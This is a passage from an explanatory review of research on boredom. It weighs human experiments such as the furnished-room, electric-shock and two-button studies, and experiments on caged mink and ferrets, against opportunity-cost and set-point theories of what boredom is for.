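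The effect of a single instruction in the second experiment seems more informative. Students who thought there was a strategy to find were 15 points less bored than those who knew there wasn't, although they won no more often and were more frustrated. In the first experiment, students who always lost were less bored than those who always won, although both could predict the next result equally easily, so boredom cannot have depended only on predictability. The losers may have been less bored because they thought they still had something to work out. This is close to Agrawal and colleagues' model, in which boredom depends on what remains to be learned, provided the model uses what a person believes they could learn rather than what they actually could. But the instruction also made students care more about winning, so part of its effect may have come from making the task more meaningful.

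The winners rated their boredom at 54 after only 20 rounds. Students took about a second to choose in each round, so the 20 rounds can't have lasted more than a few minutes. In Agrawal and colleagues' simulation, boredom comes from growing uncertainty about other activities, which probably builds too slowly to explain boredom that sets in this quickly.

Together these experiments suggest that boredom is not just a response to too little stimulation, though many researchers define it that way in animals. If too little stimulation were the only cause, making a task busier or harder could relieve boredom but never cause it. In the air-traffic task, extra difficulty relieved boredom only up to a point, and beyond that it made people more bored.

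One way to keep the original view is to count as stimulation only the information a person can use. Trudel, Risko and colleagues (2025), in *Boredom signals deviation from a cognitive homeostatic set point*, argue that people cannot get anything meaningful out of a situation that is too chaotic, and almost immediately get everything they can out of a monotonous one. This explains why both chaos and monotony are boring. Radio static, for example, is loud and constantly changing, but it soon leaves a listener with nothing to do. However, experimenters can then no longer measure stimulation from the task alone, because a page of algebra may absorb one person and be no better than static to another. The original view may still be adequate for an animal in a bare cage, which is unlikely to be bored by too much complexity.

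### A jigsaw nobody may touch

In *Rich environments, dull experiences*, Struk, Scholer and colleagues (2020) tested the opportunity-cost model's prediction that an activity is more boring when better ones are close at hand. They asked 228 students to sit alone in a room for 15 minutes and entertain themselves with their thoughts.

One room contained a chair, a desk, a filing cabinet, an empty bookshelf and a chalkboard without chalk. The other had the same furniture, plus chalk, a laptop showing the Google home page, a partly built Lego car, a partly finished jigsaw, paper and crayons. Students in both rooms had to stay seated, stay awake and leave everything alone. A camera hidden in a coffee mug recorded whether they complied.

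Of these students, 182 followed the rules, 91 in each room. On a scale from 1 to 9, their average boredom during the quarter of an hour was 4.47 in the furnished room and 3.62 in the empty one. The jigsaw and Lego therefore increased boredom by 0.39 of a standard deviation, which is modest, and both averages are below the middle of the scale.

The students in the furnished room were more bored, even though the room had more to look at and think about. A simple stimulation theory would predict the opposite.

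It is less clear that the objects affected boredom in particular, because they may also have frustrated the students. About a quarter of the students in the furnished room broke the rules, compared with about 15% in the empty one. When Struk and colleagues included the rule-breakers, the difference in boredom was about the same, at 0.35 of a standard deviation, but the furnished room also raised frustration by 0.34. Among the students who followed the rules, the difference in frustration was smaller and not statistically significant, and the difference in boredom remained after adjusting for it. Still, the full sample suggests that being told not to touch a half-finished jigsaw frustrated some students.

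Among students who followed the rules, the difference in how much they wanted to do something could also be due to chance. The averages were 5.01 and 4.43, although Danckert and Elpidorou later wrote that the desire to engage was higher in the furnished room. Most definitions of boredom include this desire. Struk and colleagues suggest that the effect on it may have been too weak to detect, or that people can become more bored without wanting more strongly to do something. The first seems more likely to me, since students who were more bored generally had a stronger desire to do something, with a correlation of 0.77.

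The experiment may also not have changed opportunity cost at all. Only available alternatives count towards it, and students who meant to obey the rules could not do the jigsaw. If boredom tracked the true opportunity cost, these students should have been equally bored in both rooms. Perhaps boredom responds to the alternatives people can see, even those they aren't allowed to take. This would be a reasonable shortcut for an animal, since few things in the wild are both visible and forbidden, although a rival's food might be an exception.

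Danckert and Elpidorou suggest instead that the objects raised students' expectations. Students who see a Lego car in the room may expect to have something to do, so sitting quietly falls short of what they expected. An experimenter could test this explanation against opportunity cost by varying what people expect before they enter the room while keeping its contents the same.

The experiment provides little evidence about people who are often bored, because Struk and colleagues excluded those with high scores for boredom proneness. They did this because leaving out the most boredom-prone people in pilot work had raised the effect of the objects from 0.42 to 0.66 of a standard deviation. One would expect the opposite if boredom-prone people were especially sensitive to opportunity costs, as Struk and colleagues speculate they are. But the pilot had only 80 people, and the most boredom-prone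 may have been so bored in the empty room that the objects could add little.

### Effort, fatigue and the desired level of engagement

Danckert and Elpidorou think that opportunity cost alone cannot distinguish boredom from strain or tiredness, because it can be the same in all three. For example, someone doing long division while friends play a game outside misses the same game whether they feel bored, strained or tired.

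Danckert and Elpidorou propose instead that people try to keep their mental engagement within a desired range, which they call a Goldilocks zone. This requires a desired level, a way to monitor the actual level, and a way to compare the two. Boredom is one of the feelings that arise when the actual level falls outside the range. Somebody who wanted an undemanding afternoon may therefore not be bored by a repetitive task, and even an objectively interesting task can bore somebody who expected more from it.

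Trudel and colleagues compare boredom to the regulation of body temperature. When the body gets too cold, shivering helps return it to a set point, the value it is regulated to keep. This correction after the fact is called homeostasis. In allostasis, the body anticipates what it will need and adjusts the set point itself. Trudel and colleagues think that a bout of boredom works like shivering, and that boredom proneness comes from a badly adjusted set point. A person who has come to expect constant excitement will find few activities exciting enough, and each disappointment may confirm their view that nothing is worth doing.

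In their answer to the objection about effort, boredom is one of several signals that engagement has left its desired range. Effort occurs mainly at the upper end, where a task demands more than a person can comfortably give. They cite cases in which boredom doesn't track effort. A person relaxing in the sun makes no effort and a person learning a difficult skill they love works hard, but neither is bored. If the skill is too hard, the learner will feel strained while they keep trying and bored once they can no longer make sense of it.

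This handles one version of the objection better than the opportunity-cost model does. Someone relaxing in the sun the day before a tax return is due may be giving up something very valuable, and may feel guilty about it, without being bored. But this doesn't show that opportunity cost is irrelevant, because Agrawal and colleagues' model is also based on opportunity costs and does separate boredom from fatigue. Trudel and colleagues reply that this model covers how people respond to the two feelings, while their own account covers a wider function that the feelings share. Their reply doesn't explain how boredom differs from effort at the upper end, where their account says a person can feel both.

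Another difficulty is that people usually avoid mental effort when they can, though they might be expected to seek it out if they want to be engaged. Trudel and colleagues respond that the desired level need not be the highest one, and that people do take up demanding activities for their own sake, such as playing music or building model cathedrals from toothpicks. This is fair, but it makes the desired level hard to pin down, because almost any amount of effort could be the amount someone wanted.

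### Can anyone measure the right amount of engagement?

The claim that people get bored when their engagement is outside a desired range can be tested only if researchers can identify that range without using boredom as evidence. If a person's boredom is the only evidence that their engagement was outside the range, the claim cannot turn out to be false.

Trudel and colleagues acknowledge that the air-traffic and rock, paper, scissors experiments measure engagement only indirectly. They say researchers have yet to decide how to measure the limits of the range, and suggest using mistakes on a task, people's own reports, bodily measures such as heart rate and pupil size, or some combination. None of these looks sufficient alone. For example, the students who won every round of rock, paper, scissors made no meaningful mistakes, yet they were the most bored group.

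Brain activity is a similarly ambiguous sign of boredom, because the default mode network is active during boredom but also when people plan ahead or reminisce, which can be absorbing. Trudel and colleagues add that the tasks neuroscientists give people in scanners are generally repetitive and uninteresting, so some participants whose scans are meant to show an engaged brain may have been bored.

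Struk and colleagues measured how long students thought before each choice in the games and how much they varied their patterns of play, both of which could indicate engagement. As expected, students who believed there was a strategy to discover took longer to choose than those who knew the computer was playing at random (2.6 seconds on average, against 1.5), and varied their patterns slightly more. Across individuals, however, these measures predicted boredom poorly. In the second experiment, boredom had a correlation of −0.24 with thinking time and close to zero with varied play. Either boredom also depends on something else, or these are weak measures of engagement.

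Elpidorou, in *The Nature and Value of Boredom*, defines satisfactory engagement more explicitly. A person is satisfactorily engaged with something if they are paying attention to it and judge the psychological cost of doing so acceptable. Researchers could measure both parts without mentioning boredom. For example, they could track attention by occasionally asking what the person is thinking about, and measure the cost by asking how much money the person would want to continue for another ten minutes. The amount might still reflect boredom, because people ask for more to continue with something that bores them. It would also reflect fatigue and discomfort, so researchers would have to vary these separately.

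Elpidorou also distinguishes a weak functional view, that boredom has the function of restoring engagement, from a strong one, that boredom is simply whatever state has that function. He adopts only the weak view. The strong view would make the measurement problem worse, because a feeling that did nothing to restore engagement would not count as boredom, even if it felt like boredom.

Perhaps the best test of the set-point theory would be to ask people how demanding they would like the next ten minutes to be, assign them at random to easier or harder tasks, and then measure their boredom. If the theory is right, boredom should be lowest when the task matches the earlier answer, even for people who asked for something very easy. If moderately difficult tasks are least boring whatever people asked for, Westgate and Wilson's simpler idea of matching demands to ability would be enough. This test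 would still rely on people knowing what they want, which bored people often don't, but they would at least answer before the task could affect what they said.

### Restless or half asleep

Researchers also disagree about what boredom does to the body. *Methodological approaches to boredom and its measurement* lists both low and high arousal among the features of boredom. Bored people yawn, but if boredom exists to make people change activity, we might also expect them to be restless and have a raised heart rate.

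In questionnaires, people usually rate boredom as a state of low arousal. Danckert suspects that this is partly because they remember that nothing was happening and conclude that they must have felt sluggish, even if they were agitated at the time.

Trudel and colleagues say that studies of heart rate and skin conductance, which rises when people sweat slightly, split almost evenly on whether boredom involves high or low arousal. In one experiment, Merrifield and Danckert showed people a boring video of two men hanging up laundry. Compared with people watching something sad, these viewers had a higher heart rate and more of the stress hormone cortisol, but lower skin conductance. A researcher could therefore have called them highly aroused or barely aroused, depending on the measure used. Danckert interprets a rising heart rate with falling skin conductance as a sign of failing attention.

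Whether boredom looks calm also depends on what it is compared with. Jang and colleagues found that heart rate was lowest in bored people, but they compared boredom with pain and surprise, and almost any state would look calm next to pain. Comparing bored people with the same people at rest would be more useful, although people resting in a laboratory may get bored too.

A bored person may be drowsy and restless at the same time, or go from one to the other. Danckert and colleagues had people read a passage about the properties of soil and another from a Harry Potter novel. While people read about soil, their ratings of sleepiness and restlessness both rose sharply. Danckert suggests a sequence for someone doing their taxes. At first the task is dull and arousal falls. The person then tries harder, fidgets or makes another coffee, and becomes agitated when this doesn't work. Eventually they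 give up and arousal falls again.

Arousal could plausibly rise and then fall during boredom, which would explain why studies that measure it at different moments disagree. As support, Danckert cites students who always lost at rock, paper, scissors, saying that they were aroused at first but that this faded as they kept losing. But in the experiment that Struk and colleagues published, students gave ratings only once, after the last round, and none of the questions was about arousal, so the ratings cannot show this pattern.

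Danckert and Elpidorou describe a more recent study in which researchers used changes in heart rate to decide when to ask people how they felt. No emotion had a distinctive pattern of bodily changes. People reported boredom more often when arousal was low, but the most common pattern accompanying boredom included a raised heart rate. Danckert and Elpidorou conclude that arousal is not essential to what boredom is or what it does. If they are right, researchers cannot identify boredom in a person from a heart monitor alone, and have even less reason to rely on one for an animal, which cannot report how it feels.

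## What bored people do

If boredom prompts people to redirect their effort, bored people should change what they are doing more readily than others in the same situation. Psychologists have tested this by offering bored people unpleasant pictures, electric shocks and a choice between two slightly different buttons.

### When a feeling wears off

Bench and Lench start from a gap in functional theories of emotion, which usually hold that emotions reflect how a person's goals are going. People are happy when they reach a goal, angry when something blocks it but they could still succeed, anxious when something threatens it, and sad when they have lost it. People also drop one goal and take up another all the time, but of these emotions, only extreme sadness explains why.

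Bench and Lench argue that boredom sets in when an emotional reaction fades, and that it pushes the person to look for another goal. Someone who gets a balloon is happy for a short time, and someone who has just married is happy for much longer, but both feelings weaken. By then the person is no longer succeeding or failing at the same rate, so another goal may have more to offer. Their account allows for a weak first reaction, as it must, because repetitive laboratory tasks bore people who never felt strongly about them.

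If fading emotion triggers boredom, what bored people want should depend on what they have just been feeling. Someone bored by a funny film might want a sad one, and someone who has been speeding through traffic might want a lecture. Bored people would therefore sometimes choose things that feel bad. Bench and Lench think this can be worthwhile, because people who have never crossed a dangerous river can't know what is on the other side. Their example gives a good reason to take risks to learn something, but little reason to want the opposite of one's last feeling, since crossing teaches the same thing whatever mood the traveller was in.

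In 2013, researchers had little direct evidence of what bored people do. In one of the few experiments they could find, people did a boring task and then chose between two further studies. They could answer questionnaires about everyday matters, such as how often they ate breakfast, or watch a film that would upset them. Only a small share chose the film, and those who did had experienced less sensory stimulation than the others.

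### Cockroaches and dirty dishes

*Boredom drives people to seek new experiences* (Dolan, 2025) describes three experiments that Bench and Lench later ran. In the first, 55 students looked at the same neutral pictures repeatedly and rated how bored they were. They then chose between more neutral pictures and a new, unpleasant set that included cockroaches and dirty dishes. More than half chose the unpleasant set, and the more bored they were, the more likely they were to choose it. Their general tendency to get bored did not affect their choice. *The meaning of boredom* (Lench, 2016) adds that bored people chose new unpleasant pictures even over familiar pleasant ones.

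In the first experiment, the unpleasant pictures were also the only new ones, and there was no unbored group for comparison. The second experiment fixed both problems. Bench and Lench randomly assigned 150 people to conditions in which some viewed repeated neutral pictures for about 12 minutes, while the others saw them briefly or not at all. Participants could then choose between two new sets, one unpleasant and one neutral. The bored group chose the unpleasant set more often and reported a stronger desire for something new, and this desire partly accounted for their choices.

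People who aren't bored also like looking at some unpleasant things. In *Choosing the negative*, a series of studies of morbid curiosity, people preferred unpleasant social pictures to neutral ones 70% of the time in a pilot and 62% in the first main study. But morbid curiosity should affect bored and unbored people alike, so it can't easily explain the difference between the groups in the second experiment. The studies also found no such preference for unpleasant pictures of nature, a category that probably includes cockroaches.

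Satiety is harder to rule out. After looking at neutral pictures for 12 minutes, people may have had enough of them, as the rats described earlier may have had enough of their favourite food. These people would then pick the unpleasant set and say they wanted something new even if boredom wasn't the cause.

In the third experiment, 145 people looked repeatedly at either pleasant or unpleasant pictures until they were moderately bored. They then chose among four new sets: one more pleasant, one more unpleasant, one similar to what they had seen and one neutral. More than 70% chose a set that differed from what they had seen, but random choices would have produced 75%, because three of the four sets were different.

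As Bench and Lench predicted, people bored by pleasant pictures, such as desserts, often moved to more unpleasant ones, such as a snarling dog, and people bored by unpleasant pictures tended to move the other way. But satiety, or being tired of one kind of picture, could also explain this, and the experiment had no unbored group. Offering something other than pictures could separate the two explanations. Bored people should be keener than others to hear an unpleasant noise, but people who are only tired of pleasant pictures should not.

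In all three experiments, people made a single choice and gave up almost nothing to make it, and Dolan notes that nobody checked whether the choice made them less bored. Danckert and Elpidorou point out that novelty doesn't always relieve boredom, and that people absorbed in a familiar activity aren't bored by it. Novelty therefore seems to be only part of what bored people want.

### Electric shocks

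*Just think* (Wilson, Reinhard and colleagues, 2014) is the best-known evidence that people will do unpleasant things to avoid boredom. It reports 11 studies in which people generally didn't enjoy spending 6 to 15 minutes alone with nothing to do but think. In one study, 55 students first tried a mild electric shock, and about three quarters said they would pay not to have it again. The students then sat alone for 15 minutes with a button that delivered the same shock. They were told to entertain themselves with their thoughts and that they could choose whether to press the button.

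*Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure* (Eder, Maas and colleagues, 2022) reports that 25 of the 55 students shocked themselves at least once, including 71% of the men and 26% of the women. Two students pressed the button more than a hundred times.

This is weaker evidence about boredom than it first appears. Only about half the students both rated the shock as unpleasant and said they would pay to avoid it. Most of those who pressed the button did so once or twice. *Is thinking really aversive?*, a critical commentary, objects that nearly everyone therefore spent almost all of the 15 minutes just thinking. The students who shocked themselves did not rate the time as significantly more boring than the others did. No group had both the button and something interesting to do, so the study cannot show that having nothing to do led to more shocks.

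In *Would you fund this movie?*, their reply to the commentary, Wilson, Gilbert and colleagues (2014) say they had expected people to enjoy thinking and were surprised when they didn't, even with time to choose their topics beforehand. This supports their claim that people find it hard to entertain themselves with their thoughts, but it doesn't establish why some participants pressed the button.

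Eder and colleagues studied this in four experiments with 254 people. They set each person's shock to a slightly painful level, then raised it by 30% so that everyone was more likely to find it unpleasant.

| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 | Study 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What people could press | Four buttons: mild, familiar, strong and random shocks | The same, after trying each one | Mild, familiar and strong shocks, and a button that did nothing | One button, with or without help in thinking of something |
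| Minutes alone | 15 | 15 | 15 | 6 |
| Shocked themselves | 62 of 70 | 47 of 59 | 30 of 34 | 54 of 91 |
| Correlation between boredom and number of presses | 0.31 | 0.14 | −0.14 | 0.06 |

Wilson and colleagues had suggested that people shocked themselves to escape the difficulty of thinking. If so, they should choose the least painful distraction, but in the first study most people tried every type of shock. In the third study, people pressed a button that gave a mild shock more often than one that did nothing. In the fourth, giving people pleasant or unpleasant topics to think about made no clear difference to how many shocked themselves. These results are a problem for the idea that people were escaping their thoughts, but less of a problem for the idea that they were bored, because a bored person has little reason to press a button that does nothing.

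Eder and colleagues think many people were curious about the shocks. They point out that 89% of people shocked themselves in the first study but only 80% did in the second, where people had tried each shock beforehand. They report this drop as statistically significant, but their test appears to treat the 89% as an exact figure. The drop is no longer significant once the comparison allows for chance in both groups. Curiosity also doesn't easily explain why the typical person took 10 shocks in the first study but 22 in the second, when they already knew what each one felt like.

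The timing doesn't fit boredom very well either. In the last two studies by Eder and colleagues, people first pressed a button after an average of 47 and 29 seconds, and pressed most often in the first few minutes. If growing boredom were driving them, they should have pressed more as time went on. But perhaps shocks also become boring after a while. An experimenter could test this by keeping the button switched off for the first ten minutes. If boredom matters, people should press it sooner and more often once it is switched on than people who could use it from the start.

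The people in these studies may not have been very bored. Their average boredom in each of the four studies was slightly below 5 on a scale from 1 to 9, where 5 was neutral. In the first study, people who were more bored gave themselves more shocks, but there was no clear relationship in the other three. However, people rated their boredom only after the waiting period. If shocks relieved boredom, those who were initially most bored might have shocked themselves most and then reported ordinary levels of boredom.

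Other experiments come closer to a proper test by comparing boredom with sadness. Danckert and Elpidorou report that participants who were made to feel bored shocked themselves more often than those who were made to feel sad. So feeling bad is not enough to explain the shocks. But whatever makes people sad in a laboratory, such as a film, may also hold their attention and make them less likely to press the button. To rule this out, experimenters would need a comparison group doing something absorbing but not sad. If that group pressed the button as little as the sad group, it would suggest that being occupied keeps people from pressing it.

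Danckert and Elpidorou suggest that people shocked themselves because boredom signals high opportunity costs, though they admit it is unclear why such costs should lead to self-harm. That explanation is an odd fit, because the shock was the only alternative in the room and most people had said they would pay to avoid it. The idea that boredom pushes people towards anything different fits better. If that idea is right, boredom can move people to something worse, and the shocks are not evidence that it moves them to something better.

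### Two buttons, one of them duller

A bored person may also want information. *Getting trapped in a dead end?* (Bieleke, Wolff and Keller, 2022) cites Geana and colleagues as evidence that boredom plays a pivotal role in exploration. But Geana and colleagues found a link between boredom and prediction errors, which concerns what makes people bored. A test of the functional account also has to measure what bored people do.

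In *Experienced entropy drives choice behavior in a boring decision-making task*, Seiler, Dan and colleagues (2022) asked people to choose between two buttons about 300 times. Each press showed a picture of an ordinary object or, in another version, played a spoken word. One button always produced the same picture or word, while the other drew from a set of 449 pictures or 300 words. Neither button carried a reward or penalty.

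People began to avoid the monotonous button within a few tens of presses, and soon chose the varied one about 80% of the time. This happened with both pictures and words, in two laboratory groups and, to a somewhat lesser extent, in an online group. Seiler and colleagues also ran versions in which both buttons were equally monotonous or equally varied, to adjust for people who simply preferred the left or right button.

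In a further experiment with 148 people, they varied the sizes of the two sets to find out what exactly people were avoiding. They measured variety as entropy, which is how unpredictable a sequence is, in bits. If a button shows one of n pictures with equal chance, its entropy is

H = log₂ n

A button with one picture therefore has an entropy of 0 bits, a button with eight pictures has 3, and a button with 64 has 6, so each step adds 3 bits. People avoided the duller button more when choosing between one picture and eight than when choosing between eight and 64. If they were responding to the contents of the sets, they should have avoided it equally in both cases.

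Seiler and colleagues explain this by what people had actually seen. Someone who has pressed each button 20 times has seen at most 20 different pictures from the set of 64, so the entropy of what they have seen from that set is at most 4.3 bits. They have probably seen most of the pictures in the set of eight, for an entropy of about 2.7 bits. The difference is at most 1.6 bits, compared with about 2.7 for the choice between eight pictures and one. In Seiler and colleagues' model, this experienced entropy was a major predictor of which button people pressed next.

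This is some of the best evidence that people move away from monotony, but it is less clear that boredom makes them do so. In one laboratory group of 53, people who reported more boredom avoided the dull button more, confirming a similar result in an earlier group. The correlation was 0.32, so boredom accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in avoidance. Seiler and colleagues also argue that the behaviour isn't curiosity, because people rated the task as unpleasant and unexciting, much as they rated imagined boredom and nothing like imagined curiosity. But these ratings cover the whole task, and someone could be bored overall and still mildly curious about the next picture.

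People continued to prefer variety even though avoiding the dull button didn't visibly relieve the boredom that supposedly caused this preference. On a scale of 0 to 100, average boredom rose from 35 before the task to 91 afterwards, whichever button people had favoured. However, the functional account doesn't require every change to help, and the experimenters had offered nothing better to do.

Monotony might cause the boredom and the avoidance separately. To rule this out, an experimenter has to change how bored people feel without changing what the buttons do, and a clock that runs at the wrong speed could do this. In an older experiment that Bench and Lench describe, people worked for 20 minutes in front of a clock that ran fast or slow. Those whose clock showed that 10 minutes had passed were more bored than those whose clock showed 30. If people with a slow clock also avoided the dull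 button more, that would be good evidence that boredom affects the choice, though not conclusive, because people who think less time has passed may have other reasons to behave differently.

Even if bored people switch more, they may not switch at the right time. A computer version of the berry patches described earlier could test this. If boredom helps people keep track of what a patch is worth, bored people should leave a poor patch promptly and stay longer when the next one is far away. If boredom is only an urge to get away, they should leave too early whether the next patch is near or far, and lose more berries when it is far.

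### People who don't get started

People who are often bored are the hardest for the functional account to explain. They should change activity the most, but they often fail to act on the feeling, which Danckert and Elpidorou call a "failure to launch". Looking for something new usually isn't very hard, so a lack of opportunity seems unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Bieleke, Wolff and Keller asked 323 online workers what they usually do when they have to give up a goal. Boredom-prone people were less likely to take up a new goal (a correlation of −0.32), but no more or less likely to let go of the old one. In a second study, of 97 students during the pandemic, boredom-prone people found it easier to let go of a goal but were again worse at starting something else.

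The same researchers measured how strongly people try to avoid or escape boredom, using statements such as "When I feel bored, I must do something about it immediately". Online workers with a stronger urge to escape were slightly more likely to take up new goals, with a correlation of 0.12. They were not more likely to let go of old ones. This counts modestly against the functional account, because Bench and Lench expect boredom to prompt both. But the questions were about goals that had become impossible, and people can also be bored with achievable ones.

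When boredom-prone people do act, the results are often bad. Besides the gambling, drug use and aggression mentioned earlier, researchers have linked boredom proneness to heavy drinking, emotional eating and unsafe driving. Several studies found that boredom-prone people were more likely to break social-distancing rules during the pandemic. Danckert and Elpidorou report that researchers have also blamed boredom for sabotage, truancy and sadistic behaviour.

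Most of these links concern boredom proneness, not single bouts of boredom. Boredom-prone people also tend to have poor self-control; among the online workers, boredom proneness and self-control had a correlation of −0.62. Poor self-control alone could lead someone to gamble, drink and break rules, and it could also keep them from starting anything useful.

Bench and Lench describe studies in which people whom experimenters had just made bored viewed their own group more favourably, treated members of other groups more harshly, and turned to nostalgic memories. The researchers who ran these studies think that boredom makes people look for meaning, which belonging to a group partly provides. Bench and Lench prefer the explanation that bored people want any change from their present state, but that doesn't by itself explain why they would be harsher towards outsiders.

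### Answering the charge that boredom does harm

One reply is that boredom is a useful signal that works badly in some people. Danckert and Elpidorou argue that people try to stay within a desired range of engagement. They suggest that boredom-prone people may have a range so narrow that few activities fall within it, or may misjudge how engaged or successful they are.

Researchers could test this reply because the two faults should look different. Someone with a narrow range would find most tasks boring but stop being bored once they found one that suited them, while someone who misjudges their engagement might be bored even by a task they chose and do well at. An experimenter could let boredom-prone people choose among many activities, improve or worsen the chosen one without warning, and see whether their boredom follows the change. If it follows as closely as other people's boredom does,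 the signal is working and the problem lies in what they do next. Without such a test, a defender could call the signal faulty whenever boredom did harm, and no finding could count against the account.

Another reply is that boredom pushes people to change without determining how. Lench adds in Texas A&M University's *Feeling bored?* (2025) that people respond to boredom differently, some with new goals and others with frustration, self-blame, or risky behaviour such as drug use.

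If this reply is right and the push has no direction, people who feel it strongly should do more good things as well as more bad ones. Bieleke, Ripper and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Boredom is the root of all evil*, a survey of 636 people. People more prone to boredom reported more harmful ways of dealing with it and fewer beneficial ones, but people with a stronger urge to escape boredom reported more of both. This fits the prediction, although people who say they would do anything to avoid boredom may just be generally active, or inclined to agree with strongly worded statements.

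Even if this reply is right, it weakens the claim that boredom evolved to redirect effort. An urge to do something else, without any indication of what, is useful only if the things people are likely to try are, on average, better than what they are doing. Bench concedes something similar when he tells Dolan that boredom would be an advantage in some circumstances but not in others, where it would be a disadvantage. Whether it was an advantage overall depends on how often people faced each kind of circumstance, which experiments with pictures and shocks can't establish.

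The last reply is that modern surroundings are to blame. The urge to try something different may have been fairly safe when the alternatives were a new path or another person's company, and become dangerous once they included casinos and drugs. This is plausible for gambling and drug use, but less so for cruelty and rule-breaking, which don't require modern technology.

The reply can be tested in part. If easily obtained, intense rewards make boredom harmful, then bored people should gamble and take drugs less where these are hard to get, and should not make up for it with other harmful behaviour. Researchers could start by comparing bored people's behaviour in the same places before and after a casino opens. In a comment on the shock study, the British Psychological Society asks whether the constant stimulation of modern life has made people uneasy with their own thoughts, and calls for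 samples from other cultures. Wilson and his colleagues deny that their results come from the internet shortening people's attention. According to Boing Boing's *Study* (2014), Wilson favours the idea that mammals evolved to watch their surroundings for dangers and opportunities, so that several minutes of looking inward is unnatural. If he is right, people in societies without smartphones should also dislike sitting alone with their thoughts.

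None of these comparisons could show that boredom used to do more good than harm. People who live by foraging today could provide some evidence if those who get bored sooner find more food or have more surviving children. But researchers would have to measure boredom separately from restlessness and general energy, which might also help people find food.

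## Experiments with captive animals

Mink can't report boredom, so researchers have to infer it from behaviour. This is hard when the main symptom is inactivity. Meagher and Mason mention that one paper described piglets in bare pens as bored and a later one described them as apathetic, largely because of the same inactivity.

### A test with three possible answers

To distinguish boredom from apathy and from anhedonia, the loss of pleasure, Meagher and Mason showed animals many different things and observed which ones interested them. Boredom should raise interest in everything, even unpleasant things. Apathy should lower interest in everything, and anhedonia should lower interest only in rewards.

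An animal's interest in unpleasant things is the most useful evidence of boredom. If it is keen only on treats, it might be hungry, or stress might have made its brain more sensitive to rewards. Neither would explain why it hurries over to something unpleasant.

Meagher and Mason tested 29 mink at a research farm in Michigan. For about seven months, 16 of them had lived in plain wire cages measuring 75 by 60 centimetres, each with a nest box. The other 13 had the same cage plus a tunnel to a second cage, which was twice as wide and contained running water to wade in, shelves, and objects such as rubber dog toys. These mink got new objects every month.

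The researchers presented ten things one at a time, on or in front of the cage, and watched each mink for five minutes. They had sorted the things beforehand:

- Unpleasant: a puff of air, a glove used for handling mink, the silhouette of an eagle, and bobcat urine.
- Neutral: a plastic bottle, a maraca, a peppermint scent and a scented candle.
- Rewarding: a moving toothbrush, which mink like to chase, and, for males only, the faeces of a female.

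The researchers recorded how soon each mink touched the object with its nose or front paws, how long it kept touching the object, and how long it faced it. The eagle moved about out of reach, so they recorded only how long each mink faced it.

The mink in plain cages touched things sooner, whether the things were unpleasant, neutral or rewarding. They also spent longer touching and facing them, although when each category was tested separately, this difference was statistically significant only for neutral things. In another test, each mink had 15 minutes to eat up to 30 pieces of cat food, ferret treats or hot dog, and the mink in plain cages ate more. Both groups ate similar amounts of their ordinary food, so hunger doesn't explain the difference. But the difference in treats eaten was not significant under the stricter threshold Meagher and Mason used to correct for multiple comparisons.

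These results are evidence against both apathy and anhedonia. The test uses interest in stimulation to identify boredom, but it isn't entirely circular, because the mink in plain cages could have shown less interest. The test cannot show that they felt bad.

The sorting also worked less well than planned. Bobcat urine produced fewer signs of fear than the plastic bottle, and mink spent on average about three of the five minutes touching it. That left the glove and the puff of air as the only clearly unpleasant things a mink could touch. The later paper, *Boredom-like states in mink and their behavioural correlates* (Meagher, Campbell and Mason, 2017), reports that mink from both kinds of cage explored these two a good deal, and that housing made more difference to how they responded to milder things. The evidence is therefore weakest for the part of the test that best separates boredom from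 other states.

Mink in plain cages also spent more time lying still with their eyes open. If this is a sign of boredom, the mink that did it most should have been the most interested in the test. Some measures fit this prediction. For example, mink that spent more time lying awake touched rewarding things sooner. But several of the links appeared only among the enriched mink, and none passed the stricter threshold. Meagher and Mason suggest that the plain-caged mink were all so interested that they hardly differed from one another. Mink that paced a lot were, if anything, less interested, the opposite of what one would expect if pacing were a symptom of boredom. Pacing may relieve boredom, or mink that pace habitually may respond less to their surroundings.

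### Repeating the mink experiment

The 2017 experiment used 20 males, again in plain or enriched cages, with some new stimuli. An observer who did not know the hypothesis used video to time the males' contact with the stimuli.

| Compared with enriched mink, did plain-caged mink... | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Touch things for longer? | Yes | Yes |
| Touch things sooner? | Yes | No clear difference |
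| Eat more treats? | Yes, but weak evidence | No clear difference |
| Lie awake more? | Yes | No clear difference |

The difference in contact appeared again, and this time it was statistically significant for unpleasant things taken separately. The other differences disappeared. Meagher and colleagues suspect the timing was responsible, because 16 of the 20 males had just finished a ten-day mating period, with four or five opportunities to mate. This may have relieved boredom in the plain cages. The enriched males in this group were also shut out of their enriched compartments for a few hours a day during that period. Both could have made the groups more alike, but neither explains why contact still differed when speed did not.

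Results for individual objects also differed between the experiments. In the first, housing had its largest effects on how long mink investigated female faeces and the scented candle. In the second, plain-caged mink were no more interested in the candle than enriched mink.

Lying awake was again associated with greater interest, but mostly among the enriched mink. The typical enriched mink was lying awake in only about two of 340 observations (0.6%), so the link is based on very few sightings of ten animals. *Boredom-like exploratory responses in farmed mink reflect states that are rapidly reduced* (Polanco, Meagher and Mason, 2021) reports a third experiment, which found no link. Farmers therefore can't identify bored mink by whether they lie awake.

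### Passing state or lasting damage

Burn points out that severe lack of stimulation can leave animals with smaller brains and less flexible behaviour. Mink that grow up in plain cages might therefore overreact to new things for the rest of their lives, whether or not they are bored. Researchers could test this by improving an animal's surroundings and seeing how quickly its behaviour changes.

Polanco and colleagues tested a new group of 30 young male mink. Soon after moving to enriched housing, the mink spent less time touching the things that the researchers presented. The speed of the change suggests that permanent damage had not caused their earlier behaviour.

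An experiment with ferrets supports the same conclusion. Burn, Raffle and Bizley (2020), in *Does 'playtime' reduce stimulus-seeking and other boredom-like behaviour in laboratory ferrets?*, studied ferrets with and without a daily hour of playtime in a room with objects to explore and a familiar person. Each ferret was compared with itself, so differences in upbringing can't explain the results. Without playtime, the ferrets lay awake more, screeched more, slept less, and spent longer touching unpleasant and neutral things.

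The ferrets' interest in pleasant things did not change, although boredom should have raised that too. Perhaps the pleasant things were so attractive that playtime made no difference, as seems to have happened with the mink and the toothbrush. Tiredness after playing could also make ferrets sleep more and explore less. Burn and colleagues looked for effects up to 24 hours later, which makes tiredness a less likely explanation but doesn't exclude it. They had only 14 ferrets, all female, and they tried but failed to keep the observer from knowing which ones had played. The observer's expectations may therefore have affected the results, and Burn and colleagues say that the experiment needs repeating.

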